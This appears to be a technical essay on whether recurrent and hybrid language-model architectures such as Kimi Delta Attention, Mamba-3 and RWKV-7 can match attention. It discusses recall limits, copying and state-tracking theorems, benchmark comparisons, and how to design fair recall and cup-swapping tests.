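DeepSeek V4 instead merges the cached entries of neighboring tokens into shared ones, so that each query has fewer entries to search. Some layers compress lightly and then select a few entries to read, while others compress heavily and read all the resulting entries. No layer carries a fixed-size state, and the cache still grows with the text, but much more slowly. (Under the three-way wording, an entry shared by a few neighboring tokens still counts as a separate entry.) In *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling points out that V4-Pro activates 49 billion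 parameters per token, less than half of K3's 104 billion. Developers can therefore get a million tokens of context at a tolerable price without recurrence, which weakens the argument that long contexts will force every lab to adopt it.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese lab, is the best-known company to have built a large hybrid and then given it up. Its M1 model, released in June 2025, used lightning attention, a form of linear attention, in seven of every eight layers. M2, released that October, used full attention in every layer. MiniMax's pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, explained the decision in a post soon afterwards.

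Sun's main concern was quality. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale it was worse at reasoning that chains several facts together. The team found a smaller test that exposed this weakness and improved the model on it, but could not be sure that the test would still predict results at the next scale or that the model had no other weaknesses. Finding out would have taken a lot of compute.

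The other reasons were practical. Chips spent much of their time moving data instead of calculating, so the theoretical savings did not fully appear. The recurrent state was more sensitive to low-precision storage than a KV cache. New engineering was also needed for two standard ways of making a service cheaper: reusing work on a shared opening passage (prefix caching) and letting a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. MiniMax also tried mixing full attention with layers that see only a window of recent tokens, but those models got worse as texts grew longer. Sun still expected more efficient designs to win eventually, because the demand for context was growing faster than the supply of chips.

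The practical objections have weakened since then. Moonshot wrote a version of prefix caching for KDA and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Moonshot says that more than 90% of the input tokens in coding work on its service now come from the cache. High precision can still increase memory use. According to codepointer, vLLM sets aside 32 bits for each number in K3's recurrent state, although Moonshot's KDA code also accepts 16.

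The quality objection is harder to dismiss, but M1 used a weaker kind of recurrence. In the general update given earlier, lightning attention has a fixed forgetting rate and no erasing factor, so it can't replace an outdated fact the way KDA can. K3's results also show little sign of a handicap on long texts. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, Moonshot's model card reports 74.7 for K3, 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. K3 does fall behind on the hardest science questions, scoring 23.4 on the physics test CritPt against 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap could come from the architecture, as Sun would have feared, or from less training, and the scores don't show which.

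Lightning attention is still used in most layers of Ling 2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Ant Group. MiniMax's next models, M2.5 and M2.7, kept M2's design and its 230 billion parameters. M3 has 428 billion, so MiniMax had to train a new base model and could reconsider that design. M3's size doesn't show whether MiniMax kept the design, so a forecaster who relies on the M2 decision should check M3's configuration file first.

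### The record of attention-free models

Models without any attention layers are far smaller. Of the 102 open models in Raschka's gallery, xLSTM 7B, from Sepp Hochreiter's group, appears to be the only one without attention. It was released in 2025, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. The main RWKV-7 paper, from the same year, describes models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on up to 5.6 trillion tokens, and the project has since released models with about 13 billion parameters. Falcon Mamba 7B, the best-known large pure Mamba model, was released in 2024. Its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, then turned to hybrids with Falcon-H1.

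K3 has 400 times as many parameters as xLSTM 7B and activates 15 times as many per token. The difference in training compute is also large. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token:

```
xLSTM 7B        6 x 7 billion    x 2.3 trillion   = 1.0 x 10^23
RWKV-7 2.9B     6 x 2.9 billion  x 5.6 trillion   = 1.0 x 10^23
Kimi K2         6 x 32.6 billion x 15.5 trillion  = 3.0 x 10^24
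```

Even K2, a generation behind the current leader among open models, used about 30 times the compute of either attention-free model.

Compute alone doesn't explain the gap in scores. xLSTM 7B reports about 24% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives roughly 10%. Kimi Linear reached its 51.0 after 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the same estimate took a quarter of xLSTM's compute. This doesn't show that attention layers made the difference, because Kimi Linear also had a mixture of experts with 48 billion parameters and probably better data. Settling the question would require training the same recipe at the same scale without attention layers. So far, attention-free models are far behind, and labs have spent very little on them.

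### How far the best open hybrid is behind

K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the major labs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists it at 337 points on December 3, 2026, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Ninety-three days earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level.

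The lag was 52 days if measured to October 23, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro, and 64 days if measured to November 4, when Moonshot published the weights. K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights were published. The earlier date is better for a question about architecture, because the delay in publishing weights has nothing to do with what the layers can do. The closed labs may also have had equally good models in private for some time.

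K3.1 Pro was briefly near the top of Artificial Analysis's other measure, the Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the day of its release, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. By December 4, newer closed models led it by about 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open models but 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions with AI agents.

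These gaps don't isolate the effect of architecture, as K3.1 Pro's own history shows. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), from a Chinese business and technology outlet, puts K3 at about 44 on the Intelligence Index and K3.1 Pro at about 55. Moonshot gained those 11 points without repeating pretraining or adding parameters, mostly by using more compute for reinforcement learning. It switched to sparse attention to save money. More post-training on the same 69 recurrent layers therefore raised the score by about as much as the whole gap to the best closed models.

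(Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. In July, codepointer had K3 at 57.1 on version 4.1, close behind Claude Fable 5 at 59.9. The drop to 44 reflects harder tests.)

A more basic problem is that nobody outside the labs knows whether the leading models are transformers in the strict sense, so the gap between them and hybrids may not show how hybrids compare with transformers.

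### Claude, GPT and Gemini

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish no weights or layer lists for their flagship models, and most of what they have disclosed is old. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI called the model "Transformer-style" and withheld further details, citing competition and safety. Google described Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as mixture-of-experts transformers in their model cards. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method that holds its attention patterns fixed, so that model had attention layers. Any of these models could also have recurrent layers, since people use "transformer" for hybrids too, as Nvidia did for K3.

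OpenAI has released one set of weights, the gpt-oss models of August 2025, which have attention in every layer. They show what OpenAI was willing to give away at the time, so they are only weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra reportedly repeats its layers, but this is recurrence in depth, which a model can have whether it uses attention or recurrence to mix information between tokens.

Prices are also weak evidence of a model's architecture. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If GPT-6.1 Sol were cheap to use on long texts, the cause could be recurrence, sparse attention like DeepSeek's, better chips or a thinner profit margin.

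A lab's silence is almost no evidence of whether its model is a hybrid, because these labs would probably be silent either way. Suppose a forecaster thinks a given closed model has a 50% chance of being a hybrid, and that its developer would keep quiet 95% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it were not. The developer's silence should raise the forecaster's estimate only to 51%.

That leaves the open models as a guide to what the closed labs might be doing. Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia all build hybrids, while DeepSeek does not. This fits Interconnects' guess of about even odds that the closed leaders use hybrids. Chinese labs may have more reason to economize because they have fewer chips, but a chip shortage is unlikely to explain Nvidia's choice of a hybrid.

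## How to test recall from a long text

The large recurrent models described so far all keep some attention layers, mainly for recall, which means retrieving an exact item from earlier in the text. Recall is therefore the first thing to test when someone reports that a model without attention has caught up.

### What a state can hold

A recurrent head can store only as many key-value pairs without interference as its keys have entries. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out this limit in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). With the common key length of 128, a 129th pair must interfere with at least one of the others.

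The first extra pair does little damage. Suppose that the state only adds, that all keys and values have length 1, and that the values are unrelated to each other. Even with the best arrangement of N keys, the unwanted part of a typical answer has at least this length:

```
interference = sqrt(N/128 - 1)

N =   128     0
N =   129     0.09
N =   160     0.5
N =   256     1
N = 1,280     3
```

The formula follows from the Welch bound, a limit on how little a set of vectors can overlap. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) also uses this bound to describe the capacity of linear attention. At 256 pairs the interference is as strong as the value itself, but a model can often still identify the right word, because it only has to find the closest match among known words, and the interference rarely resembles any one of them. A head can therefore store at most 128 pairs exactly, but how many it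 can usefully store depends on how much interference is acceptable for the task.

The delta rule doesn't raise the limit. It can return the newest pair exactly, but each write also alters older pairs with overlapping keys, and *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) concludes that the state eventually loses distant pairs. The paper proposes adding a small cache of exact entries for the tokens that change the state most. A larger state would also help, but the computation required grows in proportion to its size. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) therefore enlarges the state and writes to only a small part of it at a time.

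Keys overlap in attention too, since a million-token text gives each head a million of them. But attention stores the entries separately, and the softmax magnifies differences between their scores. A key that scores 15 points higher than another gets about 3 million times the weight.

### The copying theorem

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how accurately any model with a fixed-size memory can copy a string, whatever its update rule. If a model has to repeat ten random bits after reading them, there are 1,024 possible strings. An 8-bit memory has only 256 states, and because the output depends only on the state, the model can reproduce at most 256 of the strings. It therefore fails at least 75% of the time. In general, the error rate is at least 1 - |S|/D^L for |S| states, D symbols and strings of length L.

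The proof holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, but it assumes that all strings are equally likely, which makes them impossible to compress. Ordinary prose has patterns, so a fixed memory can hold more of it.

Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies strings far longer than its width. It finds where the last n tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that came next there. This works unless the string being copied contains the same n tokens twice. For a string of 1,000 random letters and n = 8, the chance of such a repeat is below 1 in 200,000. The construction uses a special position encoding and proves only that suitable weights exist.

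To test whether training would find such weights, they trained models with about 160 million parameters. Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model needed. In another experiment, they trained all the models on strings of up to 50 tokens. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately on longer strings, while a transformer with the special encoding stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the only recurrent models tested were an LSTM and the first Mamba, which has no delta rule.

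The theorem rules out little for today's largest states. Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers with 96 heads each, and each head's state is a 128 by 128 matrix, for a total of about 108 million numbers. At 32 bits each, they could in principle encode about 200 million tokens, 200 times the longest text K3 accepts. If an attention-free model with a state that size forgot a phone number after 50,000 tokens, the cause would be how it had learned to use its memory, and better training or a better update rule might fix it.

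### Why a longer chain of thought doesn't help

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, proved that reasoning at length before answering can't make up for a small memory in retrieval. When the question comes after the text, the model's reasoning can draw only on the question and the state left from reading. If that state has lost a fact, no number of intermediate steps can recover it.

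The theorem covers four tasks, including finding the token at a given position and the token that followed a given one. A recurrent model fails at each of them on long enough texts if its memory, in bits, grows more slowly than the text. The same holds for deciding whether a graph is a tree (connected, with no loops), which doesn't look like a retrieval task. The proof assumes that the model reads the text once and that the question comes afterwards. The transformers that succeed have a fixed number of weights but a cache that grows with the text, so the two kinds of model aren't compared at equal memory.

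A recurrent model can close the gap with either a search tool that finds patterns in its own context or a single attention layer after the recurrent ones. With either addition and a chain of thought, a recurrent model with a tiny memory can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time, because it can write down intermediate results and look them up later. Again, these are proofs that suitable weights exist. Wen and colleagues describe the search tool as a way to understand the bottleneck, and note that no training data for it existed.

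They also ran a well-controlled experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia paragraphs. They chose 350 questions that a transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid could answer from those two paragraphs, then added up to six other paragraphs. Each model had about 1.3 billion parameters. When the paragraphs were in random order, Mamba's accuracy fell the most, and the hybrid, with only four attention layers, did much better. When the two needed paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy stayed about the same, so the extra length alone did not cause the drop.

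### The tests and how to run them

In an associative recall test, the model reads random pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and must then complete "B ?" with 3 and "A ?" with 4. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version with several queries because the older tests were too easy. Attention-free models passed those tests, which had a single query and fewer than 50 symbols, but still fell behind on real text. The new test had 8,192 symbols. Testers train small models from scratch, try several learning rates for each design so that a bad setting doesn't decide the result, and lengthen the sequence until accuracy drops. Attention solved every length up to 512 tokens with vectors of 64 entries. The attention-free designs of the time, which mixed positions with fixed learned filters, needed vectors with about as many entries as the sequence had tokens.

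The same idea works on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues picked out tokens that complete a rare word pair seen earlier in the passage, such as the surname "Rice" when "Tim Rice" appears again. These made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention models and the alternatives in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters outperformed an alternative with 1.4 billion. The 82% figure applies to designs from 2023, before Mamba and the gated delta rule, so anyone who cites it for current models should measure it again. This takes little compute because it requires only predictions from existing models.

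In the phone-book test, the model gets a list of random names and numbers, two solved examples, and then a name to look up. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. On lists of about 70 entries or more, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion), even though the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general, which is what standard training scores measure.

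**Needles and multi-step retrieval.** In a needle test, the model reads a long text with one fact hidden in it, then answers a question about that fact. RULER, the suite mentioned earlier, adds harder versions with several needles, where the model may have to retrieve one or all of them. It also has a multi-step task. For example, the text might include X = 7, Y = X and Z = Y, and the model must find every variable with the value 7.

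### How much attention is enough

The best evidence on the ratio of recurrent to attention layers comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, using six kinds of recurrent layer. The smaller models could hardly recall anything, so the recall comparison uses the larger ones. The table gives average RULER scores; the pure transformer scored 0.423.

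| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Gated DeltaNet | HGRN2 | Average of four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attention | 0.356 | 0.203 | 0.256 |
| 24 | 0.341 | 0.303 | 0.338 |
| 12 | 0.352 | 0.368 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 0.425 | 0.434 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.395 | 0.397 |

(HGRN2 is a recurrent layer with a separate forgetting gate for each channel and no delta rule.)

Wang and colleagues recommend three to six recurrent layers per attention layer. The data fit that range but don't show which end is better. HGRN2 got worse with more attention, and plain DeltaNet scored 0.417 with 24 recurrent layers per attention layer but 0.352 with 12, so differences of several points may be chance. Wang and colleagues also write that recall nearly doubles as this ratio falls from 24 to 3, but their averages rise by only 17%.

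Average scores on ordinary language tests barely changed with the ratio, staying between 0.472 and 0.480. A lab that ran only those tests could remove all attention without noticing a difference.

The kind of recurrent layer matters too. The average leaves out two kinds with negligible recall, including RetNet, which had almost none even in hybrids. Its memory decays at a fixed rate, as does that of the lightning attention in the hybrid that MiniMax gave up, so MiniMax's experience may reflect that layer more than hybrids in general. But all these models processed at most 4,096 tokens, so the study can't show whether one attention layer in four is enough for a million tokens.

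### Larger models in 2026

Newer results support hybrids at a larger scale. *Priming* (2026) describes hybrids made from the transformer Qwen3-8B, in which half the layers are recurrent. The best ones scored about 48 on a set of long-text tasks, within 1.4 to 1.7 points of the original model. They also beat hybrids that used attention over the last 512 tokens in place of the recurrent layers, even though that window took at least as much memory as the recurrent state. In *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids of Mamba and attention learned a lookup task from less data than either a pure transformer or a pure state space model.

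The recurrent layers in hybrid models may contribute very little to exact recall. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, read a text, then deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64 to 98% of their lookup accuracy with only the cache, but scored zero with only the state, even on very short lists. Instructions about which language to answer in still worked when only the state remained, but had almost no effect through the cache alone.

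With only the state, the models also recalled words that weren't in the text. After a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they tended to report that "sleep" was in it. After "sunflower" and "moonlight", they accepted "sunlight" as a word from the text.

Some of the collapse could occur because the model was never trained with half its memory deleted. But Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one text with the state from another, and in at least 99% of cases the answer took its facts from the first text and its language from the second. A hybrid's good recall score is therefore little evidence about whether recurrent layers are catching up or can do so. Training a recurrent layer alongside attention puts little pressure on it to learn exact lookup, and models without attention do show partial recall.

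*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) proves that a hybrid model whose attention covers only recent tokens can recall at most the tokens in that window plus whatever fits in its recurrent state.

### How a test can mislead

The difficulty of a recall test depends on how many unrelated facts the text contains, and the most common mistake is to measure it by the text's length instead. If a million tokens of filler contain one odd sentence, a model only has to detect and store that sentence, which takes up almost none of its state. Even a small memory can be enough for a short test. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers have room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

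A test with a single needle can rank two models in the opposite order from a test with several. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer scored 0.875 on single needles, and the transformer scored 0.559. When the text contained several needles with different keys, the hybrid scored 0.293 and the transformer 0.332. Both scored below 0.07 on the multi-step task, which was too hard to be a useful test for models of that size.

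The order of the text and the question also matters. If the name comes before the phone book, a model can look for that name and ignore the others. Jelassi and colleagues found that recurrent models did this version perfectly on texts longer than those they were trained on, and did better than some transformers.

Tests can also be unfair to transformers. The models in *LT2* (2026) were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. When tested on 4,096 tokens, the recurrent models still found needles, but those with full attention didn't. Many position encodings work badly beyond the lengths seen in training, so the failure probably has little to do with memory. Both models should be trained on texts as long as those in the test.

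### Looking things up instead

An agent that can reopen a file doesn't need to remember all of it. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) make this case for state space models in *To Infinity and Beyond*. They first prove that when the number of likely answers keeps growing with the size of the problem, a model with fixed memory eventually fails, even with a chain of thought or a single tool call. But if the model can call tools without limit, it can learn any tractable task and still work on larger problems than it trained on.

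In their experiments, Mamba learned to add numbers of up to five digits using an external memory, and could then add numbers of 1,000 digits. They also trained Mamba and Pythia to repair code in projects of up to 16 files. Pythia did better on small projects, and when the agent printed all the files at once. Mamba did better on larger projects if it had learned to run the code, change a few files and run it again.

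This is a good answer to the theorems, because the tool keeps the text and the model can read it again. It is less convincing as a general substitute for recall. The training examples showed Mamba which steps to take for each task, whereas an agent doing unfamiliar work has to recognize that there is something to look up. Suppose page 300 of a contract contradicts page 12. An attention layer automatically compares each new token with all the earlier ones, but an agent that has forgotten page 12 has no reason to search for it. It could reread the contract after every page, but that would be very slow. Transformers can use the same tools, so tools alone don't give recurrent models an advantage.

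A fair test would give the transformer and the attention-free model the same tools and number of calls. It would include tasks like the contract, where nothing in the question points to the earlier passage. If the attention-free model did as well on those tasks, its weaker unaided recall would matter much less for forecasting which agents will reach AGI.

### The score an attention-free model would need

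For recall without tools, an attention-free model should count as level if it meets the following conditions against a full-attention transformer that had the same training data and compute:

- In phone-book lookup with the question at the end, it stays within 2 percentage points of the transformer at 4,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At about 16 tokens per entry, the longest book has 8,000 entries. The transformer must score at least 90%, or the test is too hard to compare them.
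- It stays within the same margin on RULER's tasks with several needles and on its multi-step task, at the same lengths.

The 2-point margin is a judgment call, but measuring smaller gaps takes many more questions. If both models are right about 95% of the time, measuring the difference between them to within 1 point takes about 4,000 questions at each length.

Few people will pay to train a matching transformer at this scale, so a rougher standard is Kimi Linear's score of 84.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the best attention-free model scored almost 7 points below the transformer, at lengths of no more than 4,096 tokens.

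## How to test the tracking of a changing state

Recall tests favor attention because the item the model has to find stays the same. Tests of state tracking should favor recurrence because the model has to keep the current value of something that changes step by step.

The usual example is a game with five cups in a row and a different object under each. The model is given a list of swaps ("swap cups 1 and 3, swap cups 3 and 5") and has to identify the object under cup 5. Finding the last swap that mentions cup 5 isn't enough, because the object it moved there depends on the earlier swaps. The order of the swaps also matters. If three cups hide A, B and C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, while the same swaps in the opposite order give C, A, B.

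*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains that the same problem occurs in code that reassigns variables, in stories where people trade possessions, and in chess. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that every other task in a large family of state-tracking problems can be converted into tracking swaps among five or more objects. A model that can follow the cups through any number of swaps therefore has the basic ability that all these tasks need.

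### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

A fast way to solve the cup problem in parallel is to combine each pair of neighboring swaps into one shuffle, then combine those shuffles in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows with the length of the text, but a transformer has the same number of layers for every text.

In complexity theory, TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The number of gates in these circuits grows at most polynomially with the input length, and a gate may check whether at least k of its inputs are on. In NC1, the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has only two inputs. Transformers that answer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0, and the five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC1. So if the two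 classes differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it at every length without a chain of thought.

Almost all theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but no proof is known. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that two classes of algebraic computation differ. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1. Even if TC0 and NC1 were equal, transformers might still be unable to track the cups, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can do.

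The theorem is about texts of unlimited length. A transformer with 60 layers has enough depth, on paper, for the 20 rounds that a million swaps require. The theorem therefore doesn't predict failure at any particular length, and a test has to measure how far a trained model actually gets. (Repeating layers is another way to get more depth.)

A classic recurrent network doesn't have this limit, since it performs another step of computation for every token. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements. A single layer can represent each arrangement with a different state, and its nonlinear update can turn that state into the correct next one after any swap.

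### Early state space models share the limit

Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba are also confined to TC0 and can't track changes as well as the older networks can. Many people had expected them to, because these models also carry a state from token to token. S4 multiplies its state by a fixed matrix. Mamba's matrix varies with the token but is diagonal, so it only multiplies each entry of the state by a number. The order of these multiplications doesn't affect their product, and a circuit of fixed depth can do them all at once. Earlier claims that these models could imitate any recurrent network assumed an unlimited number of layers.

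Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three tasks, each with 60 possible updates, so that the tasks would differ only in how the updates combine. One was addition on a clock with 60 hours, where the order of the updates doesn't matter. The hardest used the shuffles of five objects made of an even number of swaps. A simple recurrent network learned this task with one layer, but transformers, S4 and Mamba did not learn it with any fixed number of layers. These three models also had trouble with the easier tasks, so the theorem probably isn't the only reason for their failures.

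A one-layer linear state space model could learn the hardest task once its full transition matrix, not just the diagonal, depended on the token. So a recurrent layer can track the cups without being nonlinear, but its updates must be able to mix the entries of the state so that the order of the updates affects the result.

### How the delta rule can swap two cups

The delta rule can do this if its strength b is allowed to go above 1. Suppose that each row of the state stores the object under one of three cups. To swap the first two, the layer uses the key k = (1, -1, 0)/sqrt(2), sets all forgetting gates to 1, and writes a value of zero so that nothing new enters the state. The general update then only multiplies the state by I - b k k^T:

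```
              | 1 - b/2     b/2      0 |
I - b k k^T = |   b/2     1 - b/2    0 |
              |    0         0       1 |

b = 1:  | 0.5  0.5   0 |        b = 2:  | 0  1  0 |
        | 0.5  0.5   0 |                | 1  0  0 |
        |  0    0    1 |                | 0  0  1 |
```

At b = 2, the first two rows swap. At b = 1, both rows become the average of the two objects, so they no longer show which object is where.

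The eigenvalues explain why b has to be so large. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it changes in no other way. A swap turns (1, -1, 0) into (-1, 1, 0), so it has an eigenvalue of -1. The delta rule's eigenvalue for that vector is 1 - b, which is -1 only at b = 2. If b and the gates stay between 0 and 1, as in standard Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), all eigenvalues are between 0 and 1. Such an update shrinks every part of the state that it changes, so even a series of them can't produce an exact swap.

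Values of b close to 2 work for a while. With b = 1.9, each swap leaves 5% of the old object behind. After 20 swaps of the same two cups, the first row should hold its original object again, but it holds a mixture of 56% of that object and 44% of the other. A nonlinear network can correct small errors by pushing its state back to the nearest valid pattern. A linear update cannot do this, so a model that uses one can do well at the lengths it was trained on and fail at longer ones.

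Grazzi and colleagues, in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), proposed extending the range of b to [0, 2]. They proved that with finite precision, linear recurrent models with only positive eigenvalues can't even solve parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. With the wider range, a single DeltaNet layer can follow any number of cups if each token specifies at most one swap.

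If Kimi K3.1 Pro's recurrent layers use KDA's standard ranges, none of them can swap two entries of its state. The number of recurrent layers in a model is therefore a poor guide to how well it can track state.

### Newer recurrent designs

The task becomes harder if one token can specify a whole shuffle. Moving each of five cups one place along, with the last going to the front, takes four swaps, but one delta-rule update can do only one swap. DeltaProduct solves this by applying several delta-rule updates per token, which takes more computation. Four updates are enough for any shuffle of five cups.

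RWKV-7 replaces the single strength b with a separate erasing rate for each channel. Its transition matrix is Diag(a) - k (r * k)^T, where r contains the erasing rates and * multiplies entry by entry. If every gate is 1 and every rate is 2, this is the same swap as before. The separate rates don't give it rotations, however, and Siems and colleagues list the same number of layers for RWKV-7 as for Gated DeltaNet with the wider range:

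| Design | Layers sufficient for any shuffle of three cups | Layers sufficient for any shuffle of five cups |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, b up to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| RWKV-7 | 2 | 4 |
| DeltaProduct, two updates per token | 1 | 3 |
| DeltaProduct, four updates per token | 1 | 1 |
| Complex KDA | 1 | 3 |

These figures come from constructions with hand-picked weights, so they don't show that training will find a solution.

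**Mamba-3.** This design treats pairs of state entries as points on a plane. Each token shrinks a pair and rotates it by an angle that the model computes from the token. A half turn for every 1 solves parity, and a third of a turn counts modulo 3. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, report these scores, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Model | Parity | Modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
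|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 4 | 0 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3 | 1 | 49 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed rotation | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 95 | 96 |

Rotation clearly matters for the first two tasks. Its effect on arithmetic is less clear, because a variant that linked the entries in pairs but could not rotate them scored 82. A single Mamba-3 layer also can't solve the cup problem, because two rotations in the same plane give the same result in either order. That works for tracking a clock, but the final positions of the cups depend on the order of the swaps.

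Complex KDA, which Siems and colleagues published in September 2026, lets b go up to 2 and the gates go down to -1. A gate of -1 flips one coordinate, and the delta rule at b = 2 reflects the state across any chosen line. Two reflections make a rotation, so one update can now rotate the state in a plane. For three cups, the six arrangements correspond to the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Swapping two cups is a reflection, and moving every cup one place along is a rotation by 120 degrees.

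The experiments used one-layer models trained on sequences of up to 32 shuffles. On longer sequences, Complex KDA did well with three cups and fairly well with four, though its accuracy with four fell at long lengths. Standard KDA failed. When only one of the two ranges was extended, the three-cup score at long lengths was about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that tracks only whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even would score exactly 0.2, because it can rule out three of the six arrangements but must guess among the other three.

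Training did not always find the solutions that the theory allows. One Complex KDA layer can in principle track the even shuffles of five cups, but models with the usual random starting weights didn't learn to. A smaller model learned to track them when its weights started near the known solution.

The gain has not carried over to ordinary language tests. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Complex KDA averaged 54.06% on nine tests and KDA averaged 54.09%. In hybrids with one attention layer in four, Complex KDA averaged 54.37% and KDA 53.92%, but the Complex KDA hybrid did worse on all three recall tests. Complex KDA started to use the new ranges during training, mainly in its early layers, so they have some use in predicting text. Either the tests require little state tracking or the models solve them in another way.

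Mamba-3's rotation may help more with long texts. It raised the average score on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, from 10.6 to 13.2 in models with 444 million parameters, but made almost no difference in models with 187 million (9.8 without rotation and 9.5 with it). Models with such low scores are of little practical use, and larger ones would provide better evidence.

### Where transformers are more compact

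*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, ICLR 2026) proves that a transformer can describe some formal languages with exponentially fewer parameters than a recurrent model. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, and a model describes it if it can tell which strings belong.

Such a gap can arise when a model has to detect whether the last token appeared earlier. Suppose each token is a 20-bit code. A recurrent model needs one bit of state for each of the 1,048,576 possible codes, to record whether it has occurred. An attention layer can compare the last code with all earlier ones using keys of only 20 entries. With 30-bit codes, the recurrent model would need about a billion bits and the attention layer 30 entries.

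This comparison counts the size of the model but not the memory it uses while running, such as the transformer's KV cache. The proof also uses an idealized form of attention in which each query reads exactly one position. Earlier work cited in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) showed that transformers with this kind of attention can't solve parity.

The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the results on state tracking. Attention can represent some rules compactly that take far more resources with a fixed-size state, while a recurrent layer can easily handle other rules that are impossible for attention at a fixed depth. This is a good argument for hybrids and gives no reason to expect either pure design to win.

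### Writing the state down

The best argument that transformers don't need recurrent layers is that they can track state in their chain of thought. After each swap, the model writes the new order of the cups. Each step then depends only on the last order and the next swap, so a few layers can handle it however many swaps came before. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can recognize every regular language, a class that includes the cup problem, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. With a polynomial number of steps, they can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

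The TC0 limit applies to a single pass through the model, and today's leading models rarely have to answer in a single pass. The remaining difference is mostly in efficiency. If writing out each new order takes 10 tokens, a transformer needs 10,000 tokens of output to follow 1,000 swaps, while a suitable recurrent layer does the same work as it reads. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* proves that a hybrid can sometimes use less intermediate text. But its lower bound on that text is for transformers with standard attention, while its hybrid uses a restricted gated kind, so the two models differ in more than their recurrent layers.

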